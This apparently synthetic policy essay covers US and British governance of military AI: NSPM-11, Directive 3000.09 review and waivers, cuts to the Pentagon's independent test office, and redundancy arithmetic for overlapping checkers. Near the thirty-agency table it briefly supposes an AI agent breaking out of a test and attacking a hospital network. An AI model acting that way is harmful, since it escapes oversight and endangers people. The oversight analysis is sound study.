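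### One signature can change the rule everywhere

A common rule has a weakness that a local one doesn't, because the person who controls it can change it for everyone. Hegseth did this to some extent in his January 2026 AI strategy. Until then, Responsible AI had mainly been about how the Pentagon builds and uses its systems. Hegseth added that it means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he made "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying models.

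"Usage policy constraints" are limits a vendor puts on its customers. Nguyen and Horowitz recount a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The argument for Hegseth's position is that the law and elected leaders, not a company, should decide what the military may do. A commander also needs to know that a tool won't become unavailable in the middle of a mission.

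But a lawful use can still be unsafe. A vendor may forbid a use because its engineers know the model performs badly at it, and in that case the restriction is useful information about reliability. Removing the restriction makes the Pentagon's own testing more important, but the office that wrote the guidance on trustworthy AI had seven vacant positions.

The strategy does not appear to have repealed the five principles. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of putting them into practice. But Hegseth told the CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with the strategy, so the new meaning applies to every component, though none of them agreed to it.

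NSPM-11 was a larger change because it rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance across all national security agencies. The most detailed document it replaced was the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine categories | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
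| High-impact uses | A definition and a list of examples | No category of its own |
| Minimum practices | Risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training, human oversight, regular monitoring and others | General duty to test; systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| Exceptions to safeguards | Written waivers of up to a year, renewable | No process of its own |
| Records | Annual inventory of high-impact uses; public count of waivers | Reporting rules to follow in a separate policy |
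| Main responsibility | Agency heads, chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

Some of the nine forbidden categories covered acts that were already illegal, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, and remain so. The repeal matters more where the framework went beyond the law or turned a general duty into a specific rule. For example, it barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorously testing the system and having trained people oversee the estimates. It also barred them from removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Other policies may impose some of the same limits, but agencies no longer have a single list that they can all consult.

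For high-impact uses, the framework barred agencies from using a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Agencies also had to test the system in a realistic context and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following these practices. The rules had been in force for a little over a year when Trump rescinded them.

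The framework also had weaknesses. It left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive. A chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer could not delegate that decision and had to report it to the national security adviser within three days. Breaking Defense (2024) described the package as regulating sensitive uses of AI more than banning them.

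### How critics and defenders read the change

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to the loss of detail. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect rights without explaining how. EPIC also noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

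The administration presents speed and safety as compatible. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promised troops and intelligence staff the most advanced and reliable systems "while ensuring their responsible use". Giovanni Rocco, writing for an AI policy group, welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, citing its updates of military AI policy and its efforts to hire technical staff.

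Horowitz had doubts about enforcement but saw more continuity than change in the policy, because both presidents made humans in the chain of command responsible for military AI. Nguyen read the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, with testing before deployment, monitoring during use and the ability to cut a system off. He added that such a standard depends on the means to verify it, and he wanted Congress to write the main elements into law.

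Horowitz is right about the broad aims. NSPM-11 keeps something close to the "governable" principle, defining controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But EPIC has the better argument about operating rules. The 2024 framework sets out what to do before deploying a risky system, while NSPM-11 mostly refers officials to documents that others have yet to write.

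The most important of these is the replacement governance policy, which the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems were due to issue by September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether they did. There appears to be no public report of it, but the policy covers systems that are often classified, and they could have sent it to agencies without an announcement. The policy is separate from the "super intelligence" executive order that the White House unveiled on September 29, which Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

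If officials write the policy as instructed, it could restore much of what the repeal removed. It is supposed to resemble the civilian rules, which still require minimum risk practices for high-impact AI, as OMB directed in 2025. The main harm would then be a period of uncertainty. But the White House rescinded the old guidance immediately, so there was a gap of up to three months even if officials met the deadline.

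Fragmentation may have reduced the effect. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests existing policies stay in effect until then. An agency that had written the 2024 safeguards into its own rules could still be following them. The Pentagon's five principles also rest on a separate 2020 memorandum.

This protection is limited because it takes less effort to drop a safeguard than to introduce one. A new testing rule needs a policy, a requirement, a contract clause and someone to do the work. If headquarters withdraws support, a program office only has to stop testing. The 2024 framework had the same vulnerability from the start because it also rested on a presidential memorandum. Congress could make a common minimum harder to revoke by putting it in statute, but it would then be slower to update as the technology changes.

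### Britain's single policy

Britain has a common policy for defense AI and a named official responsible for it in each major organization. The policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires the ministry to develop and use AI within national and international law and to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers quality, safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

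The named officials are Responsible AI Senior Officers. Each major organization in the ministry has appointed one to oversee compliance with the principles, according to UK Defence Journal's account of *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's progress report on the officers' work. Outsiders can therefore ask for one person who answers for AI ethics in the British Army, for example.

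This is closer to the American system than it first seems. The Pentagon also has common principles, and in its 2022 plan it told components to appoint Responsible AI leads with adequate authority and staff. Any British advantage may lie in keeping the arrangement going. In 2025, the ministry published a progress report covering its officers, while the Pentagon's council went months without meeting.

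Britain has also had trouble turning policy into practice. When the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel discussed an earlier version of the policy in May 2024, it heard from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency because they were "among the frontrunners", which implies that other organizations were behind. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) also record that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets have to cover training, skills and technical assurance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies practical challenges in applying them.

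The ministry's progress report describes the ministry's own work, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit. It establishes that the officers exist, but not that the rule is applied to individual systems. In GAO's survey, nine of ten American components had oversight bodies or were creating them, yet four of the ten reported no matching requirement for the system in question. A similar survey of British systems would show whether naming one responsible person makes the rule more likely to be applied to them.

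## Testing systems and approving their use

A rule that operators must be able to shut a system off does little good if nobody has tested the switch under realistic conditions. Testing shows whether a system meets its requirements, and approval is the decision to let troops or analysts use it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, contains some of the Pentagon's most detailed rules on testing and approving weapons that can choose their own targets.

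### What a test has to show

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but does not quantify it. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Someone therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable before a tester can report that a weapon passed. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees how those thresholds are set.

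Engineers do developmental testing while designing a system, to see whether it meets its specifications. In operational testing, troops use the system under conditions close to combat. For weapons with AI, testers must also look for unexpected behavior and confirm that technicians can quickly reprogram the algorithms using new data. Testing continues after fielding, because any software change could weaken a safety feature that worked before. If a vendor updates a model every month, a test team could have to test it continuously.

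### Competence and independence

Testers of AI systems need to know how models fail and to have the data, computers and test ranges to produce those failures. They also need to be independent of the developer, so that they can report a bad result without damaging their careers or budgets.

The need for competent testing is mostly a reason to pool resources, because experts are scarce and reliable results take many trials. If a weapon has a probability *p* of attacking the wrong target in each trial, the chance of seeing no such mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a mistake, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

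Ten components that each ran 300 trials of the same targeting model without a failure could reach the stricter figure by combining their results. But they would have to test the same version under comparable conditions, and a Navy trial over open water may reveal little about how the model performs in a city. Local testers are often better at accounting for such differences because they know the conditions in which their own service fights.

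The need for independence is a reason to separate testers from builders, but it does not require having many testers. A central laboratory that tests its own models has plenty of competence but little independence. The under secretary for research and engineering has a similar conflict, overseeing developmental testing of autonomous weapons while also serving as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and now supervising the CDAO. An Army test organization can be independent of the office that built a weapon, but it still belongs to the service that wants the weapon.

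Even a competent and independent tester may have no power to refuse approval. Directive 3000.09 divides the work among several officials.

| Official or body | Role in testing | Role in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Component that owns the weapon | Runs the tests and arranges monitoring after fielding | Submits the weapon for senior review if it needs one |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees developmental testing | Must approve before development |
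| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | Oversees operational test standards; approves test plans for major and designated programs | Has a representative on an advisory working group |
| CDAO | Issues guidance on testing AI | Has a representative on the working group |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | None specified | Must approve before fielding |
| Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | None specified | Both must approve before development and again before fielding |

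The body that knows most about whether a weapon works in combat conditions has an adviser in the room but no vote.

### How a weapon gets through Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some weapons must go through a senior review. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that this phrase never appears in the directive.

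Suppose the Army wants an armed drone that can patrol a valley and attack enemy vehicles it finds there. The program office first checks whether the directive applies. The directive covers armed drones but excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that is not a weapon system.

The office then decides whether the drone is autonomous, meaning that, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank those targets and time the shot. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review.

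Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. Another covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both apply only if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it, and the weapon targets objects such as missiles or drones, not people. The directive also exempts weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. None of these exemptions applies to the Army's drone, because it searches for vehicles to destroy.

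Before formal development begins, the Army must get approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within set limits, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check for a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

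The Army must go through a second review before it fields the drone. The acquisition under secretary takes part in this review instead of the research chief, and the reviewers require results as well as plans. The drone must have been tested in realistic conditions, and the tests must have shown that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators must have adequate training, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where troops use the drone. If later changes to the algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings take the drone outside what the officials approved, the Army must go through both reviews again.

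All three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon. This is a much stronger power than the CDAO has over a component's AI, and the government did not need to centralize development to create it.

Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, but the separate duty to test still applies. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver one of several significant loopholes that had survived from the 2012 version. Congress later required notification of waivers in a section of the annual defense act for fiscal year 2026, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

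### Who decides that a weapon needs review

The component initially decides whether its own weapon needs senior review. An expert working group will advise, but only if the component asks. Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to make components document any decision that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require anyone outside the component to confirm that decision.

That judgment can depend on a fine distinction. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The Army's drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator orders it to attack four tanks that a scout has seen at a crossroads. If the order is to attack any tank of that model in the valley, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though the hardware and most of the software could be the same in both cases.

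A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from review if its developers do not *intend* it to work autonomously in any mode. A hurried program office could leave the valley mission out of its description of the drone, even though the software can carry it out. Combatant commanders would then need specific approval to use the drone that way, but this protection depends on a commander noticing, in the middle of a war, that the policy requires approval for the mission.

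People can also disagree in good faith about how to define "autonomous weapons." Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, saw the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap and favored updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a larger change, which was to count the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. At present, a program that recommends targets to a human officer probably needs no senior review, however much the officer relies on it. Widening the definition would make such programs subject to review, but it would also give three very busy officials a lot of command software to review.

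Little information is public, so it is hard to say how often components have avoided the review by deciding that their weapons didn't need it. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that after the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process or would do so.

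The Pentagon's secrecy about particular weapons is understandable, as it is for its AI inventory, but a yearly count of reviews, exemptions and waivers would reveal much less. The Pentagon could also require the working group to confirm every exemption, since that is the decision a component has the strongest reason to make in its own favor. This would centralize that one decision without changing who designs and tests the weapon.

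### The missing update

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to have it reviewed every year. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that he has issued the update. The 2012 and 2023 versions were public, so a new one would probably have attracted attention, but the Pentagon could have kept it internal. The latest public text is from January 2023, so nobody outside the government can say what an update has changed or will change.

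The order could support quite different revisions. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also requires consistency with a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

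The directive is only a department policy, so the Secretary of Defense can change who signs off on a weapon, which weapons are exempt and when a waiver is available. Some senators want to leave less of this to the Pentagon. A Senate panel has approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### What happened when the central tester shrank

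Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to get independent assessments of new weapons. According to POGO, a private watchdog group, Congress had seen a series of embarrassing failures, including the Sergeant York air-defense gun and the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat. The office is in the Pentagon but outside the military services. It oversees their operational tests and reports to Congress every year.

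On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that he considered redundant. He cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. In the memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he estimated savings of $300 million a year and argued that the eliminated work was slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the budget was cut by almost 80%.

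The best account of the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026. The number of positions had recovered to 45 by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber group had 9 of its original 10 positions, while the land warfare group had 5 of 19. The office's list of programs to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had never fallen below 237 in the previous four years.

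As a rough measure of workload, the office had about 2.1 programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and 3.8 afterward, even though it had dropped a third of the programs on its list. If it had kept all 265, the figure would have been 5.9. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors and count administrative positions, so they are a better guide to the change in workload than to any one person's workload.

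The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs in areas where they lacked expertise (such as electronic warfare), or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

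Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the reorganization also eliminated senior deputy directors whose standing was roughly that of a two-star general. The office gave their deputy duties to action officers who supervised nobody. GAO found that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs, and that losing them had affected how relevant the services considered the office. A general may find it easier to ignore an independent tester's report, even an honest one, if the tester has little status.

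Meanwhile, the number of fast-moving programs was growing. The Pentagon uses the middle tier of acquisition pathway to prototype and field equipment without some traditional steps. In February 2026 the testing office had only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could choose this pathway to avoid operational testing. The office also abolished the directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

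Some of the 92 programs left the list because their testing was complete, or because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. Its evidence of harm comes largely from action officers who had lost most of their colleagues, and it did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a flaw the old office would have caught. GAO studied weapons in general, so its findings do not show how many AI programs lost an outside tester.

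Hegseth has a serious argument for accepting less testing, which is that a soldier who goes without a useful weapon is also in danger. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument is fairly persuasive for a cheap drone that troops can try, break and replace within weeks, but less so for an AI system that is rarely used in the situation it was built for. Such a system's flaws may not appear until a war starts, and only testing would reveal them earlier.

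Directive 3000.09 requires components to test autonomous weapons whether or not the central office oversees them. A program that leaves the list should still get tests, but it loses a check by someone outside the service. The services have test organizations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, so the Pentagon still had testers after the cuts. But in December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon and all three military departments change their test policies to involve testers when officials plan a purchase, test repeatedly as a design changes, and get continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations.

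A central tester can be more independent of the services than their own testers are, but, like a common rule, it can be weakened for every service by a single decision. One memorandum reduced independent oversight for the Army, Navy and Air Force on the same day. Leaving all testing to the services would have protected it from that decision, but then no outside office would have overseen it. Congress could protect oversight better by setting the office's minimum duties and the rank of its leaders in law. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June report, but it asked lawmakers to consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee middle-tier programs and whether its current authority over staffing and leadership positions is sufficient.

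### Shared methods and a shared range

NSPM-11 addresses the shortage of testing expertise differently, by having agencies share methods and facilities. It gave Hegseth, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before any publication.

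The memorandum also called for a shared AI test range for national security uses, but this commitment is less firm. The president's science adviser and the White House budget office had 90 days to write a roadmap for access to advanced computing, and the roadmap "should include" establishing the range if Congress provides the money. There appears to be no public confirmation that officials have submitted the methods or established the range, and the methods may be classified.

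Common test methods and shared test ranges would mainly make agencies better at testing. With common methods, the Navy could interpret an Army test result and might not have to repeat the test, and components that use the same model could combine their trials. A small agency could use a range it could never afford to build. But a standard method does not determine who carries out the test, so a program office could follow the NSA's method perfectly and still be testing its own system.

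The NSA is a reasonable choice for testing whether an adversary can break into a model or corrupt its data. Testing whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor in fog is further from its usual work. Under the 2023 directive, the research and engineering chief, the operational testing office and the CDAO each already have some responsibility for standards or guidance on testing autonomous weapons. Unless someone reconciles the new methods with theirs, program managers may be able to choose whichever methods suit them.

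### One command for drones

In 2026 Hegseth began to pull the military's separate drone programs together. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that a memo from around the start of July created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. Hegseth had already begun to put portfolio executives in charge of acquisition across the Pentagon, under the slogan "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." A portfolio manager runs purchases rather than checking them independently.

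On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to "fuse and enhance" drone operations (headline of Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The services would thus still take part in the work, under a common headquarters led by a four-star officer.

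The planning team, Project Agincourt, reports directly to Hegseth. Its November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team wants to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7 and plans to confer with Congress by the end of December on giving the command "service-like" powers, including the power to buy equipment. A new command of this kind needs authorization in law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

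So far the plan centralizes development and use, with no sign that it centralizes testing. According to the memo, the command's mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned systems and adapt them for combat. The published mission does not mention testing or safety. The command might still create a test unit, and it would be well placed to do so because it could collect results from every service's drones and notice when a failure in one also affected another. That unit would be competent, but it would work for the commander responsible for getting drones into the field.

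The command's role under Directive 3000.09 is also unclear. The 2023 text gives the duties to test autonomous weapons and submit them for review to the military departments, the defense agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Other combatant commanders appear mainly as users. If the new command starts buying weapons, an updated directive could give it the same duties as Special Operations Command. Without that change, it could be unclear whether the command or a service must submit a drone for senior review.

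Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a memo in November 2026 meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy process for approving, buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons defend bases or ships, attack only objects and have a supervising operator, so they would already be exempt from senior review. The exemption is sensible because incoming drones leave little time for a human decision. But ordinary testing is then more important, because an operator may have only seconds to notice that the weapon has locked onto a friendly aircraft.

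## When several separate systems are safer than one

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between government bodies can make the government as a whole more reliable than any of its parts. His article opened with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner "is a very redundant system". Redundancy means having more than one system or body able to do the same job, so that one can catch another's failure or take its place.

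Bureaucracies often try to avoid duplication by giving each task to one agency. An organization built that way works only if all its parts do. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), which applies Landau's argument to weapons buying, gives the example of a 100-step process that succeeds only about 37% of the time, even though each step succeeds 99% of the time. Landau's alternative drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spares. In Landau's summary, it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

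Overlap can also reveal errors that a single body would never notice. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch, and Acquisition Talk argues that nobody could have known this was too much until SpaceX built a rocket that could reach orbit for under $100 million. A reader replied that the article overstated Pentagon planners' hostility to duplication, since the same planning system had produced the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles.

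The Pentagon has put its overlapping technology offices under one chief. If Landau was right, some of that overlap may have been catching mistakes.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose three teams separately examine an AI system, and each has a 2% chance of missing a particular serious fault. If their misses are independent, meaning that one team's miss doesn't make the others more likely to miss the fault too, the chance that all three miss it is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million, compared with 20,000 in a million for a single team.

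Real teams have things in common. They may use the same test data, or believe the same wrong claim from a vendor. A common-cause failure happens when several systems fail together because they share a flaw, supplier, dataset or assumption. A simple way to account for it is to suppose that a fraction *β* of each checker's misses come from a shared cause that affects every checker at once, while the rest are independent. If *n* checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, the chance *P* that all of them miss it is approximately:

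*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

If three checkers each miss a fault 2% of the time, and a tenth of those misses are shared by all three, the chance of a shared miss is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. The chance that all three miss the fault independently is 0.018³, about 6 in a million. In total, all three miss the fault about 2 times in a thousand, which is about 250 times as often as if all their misses were independent.

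Those three checkers are still ten times better than one, but a fourth would add almost nothing because it reduces only the second term. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would reduce the joint misses almost tenfold. A government with three test teams would probably gain more by giving one of them different data than by hiring another team.

The result also depends on how officials combine the checkers' answers. These figures assume that any one checker can stop a system, as any of the three officials can in the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons. If each checker also wrongly rejects 5% of sound systems, three independent checkers with that power would reject about 14% of them. A two-out-of-three vote would bring wrongful rejections below 1%, which gives an agency in a hurry a reason to prefer it, but the panel would then pass about 1,200 in a million faulty systems instead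 of 8.

### Thirty systems acting alone

When none of the systems checks another, each added system raises the chance of at least one serious failure. Suppose 30 agencies each run their own AI system, and each system has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. The chance that none fails is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one serious failure is about 45%.

A single system shared by all 30 agencies would fail only 2% of the time, but each failure would affect every agency at once. The table compares these cases with one in between, where three suppliers each serve ten agencies.

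| Systems behind the 30 agencies | Chance that any agency is affected in a year | Agencies affected by one failure | Chance that all 30 are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, one for each agency | 45% | 1 | Practically zero |
| 3, each used by ten agencies | 6% | 10 | 8 in a million |
| 1, used by every agency | 2% | 30 | 2% |

In every row of the table, an average of 0.6 agencies are affected each year, so using more systems changes only how the failures are grouped. If the failure is a logistics tool ordering the wrong parts, a government can absorb occasional errors in single agencies more easily than the same error everywhere at once. If one failure anywhere would be a disaster, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a hospital's network, the 45% chance of at least one failure matters more, and fewer systems are safer. The table also uses the same failure rate for every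 system, although one well-staffed laboratory might do better or worse than 30 small ones.

Duplication helps when several systems check the same decision, but it adds risk when each system acts alone. Most AI systems in American agencies probably act alone. An Army maintenance tool, for example, doesn't check the Navy's. Two target-recognition models check each other only if someone runs both on the same image and has decided what to do when they disagree.

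Engineers have sometimes used separate systems deliberately. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Stopping a train or disconnecting the flap controls is a fairly safe response to disagreement, but a weapon defending a ship against an incoming missile has no such option, because holding fire is dangerous too.

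### Twenty-seven programs for one job

These arrangements work best if separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests.

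They then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates suggest this would have happened on about 127. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

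About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer works to limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Neither mistake was caused by the specification. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's code contained several of them. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. Another is that ordinary testing removes individual slips but leaves shared misunderstandings.

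Even so, the separate programs were useful. An average program failed 702 times in the million tests, while the published counts imply that an average pair failed together about 13 times. That is roughly 36 times as often as expected if their failures were independent, but about one fifty-fourth as often as a single program failed. One bad program accounts for about half of the failures, but even without it, joint failures would be at least 25 times rarer than single-program failures. An operator who ran two of these programs and stopped whenever they disagreed would have caught the great majority of errors.

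Students wrote the programs, which were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all addressed the same problem. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Independence is hard to establish for the systems that need it most. Butler and Finelli argued in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together less than once in a million trials, a tester would need about three million trials without a joint failure. Running that many realistic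 trials would be infeasible for most military AI.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

Sometimes adding a safeguard makes a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

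Sagan's first reason was that an added component can cause all the others to fail. For example, a new guard might be working for the terrorists. Similarly, each additional agency that holds a copy of a dangerous AI model gives spies another place where they could steal it. In both cases the extra safeguard itself causes the failure, which is not true of the shared misses in the formula.

People may also do less when they know others are checking for problems, which Sagan called social shirking. If five agencies use one model, each may assume that another has tested it properly. The third problem is overcompensation, when people take more risks because they feel protected. A commander might send an autonomous drone into a crowded town because a second model checks its targets, and the added danger could outweigh the benefit of the check.

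Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted the warning but questioned how strong these effects were. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together would then be 84% effective, while six would be useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100%. No public data could settle which assumption was right.

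Bunn added that a larger force, unlike a small one, has enough people to require that nobody performs a critical task alone, which limits the damage from a single traitor. He proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already ran. AI agencies could do something similar by planting known faults in a system and counting how many each test team finds, both when it works alone and when it knows that other teams are looking.

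*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms by simulating a simple security system as it added guards. Common-mode error, Sagan's term for a fault that makes all the components fail, could make the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation did not cause backfiring. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but doesn't measure how often real guards or inspectors behave this way.

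Government agencies further complicate Landau's argument because, unlike rudders, they have preferences. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticized earlier work for treating agencies' behavior as fixed. It modeled agencies that choose how much effort to make and may want a different policy from the official in charge. Two such agencies might check each other's judgments eagerly, or each might leave the work to the other.

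### Language models share many mistakes

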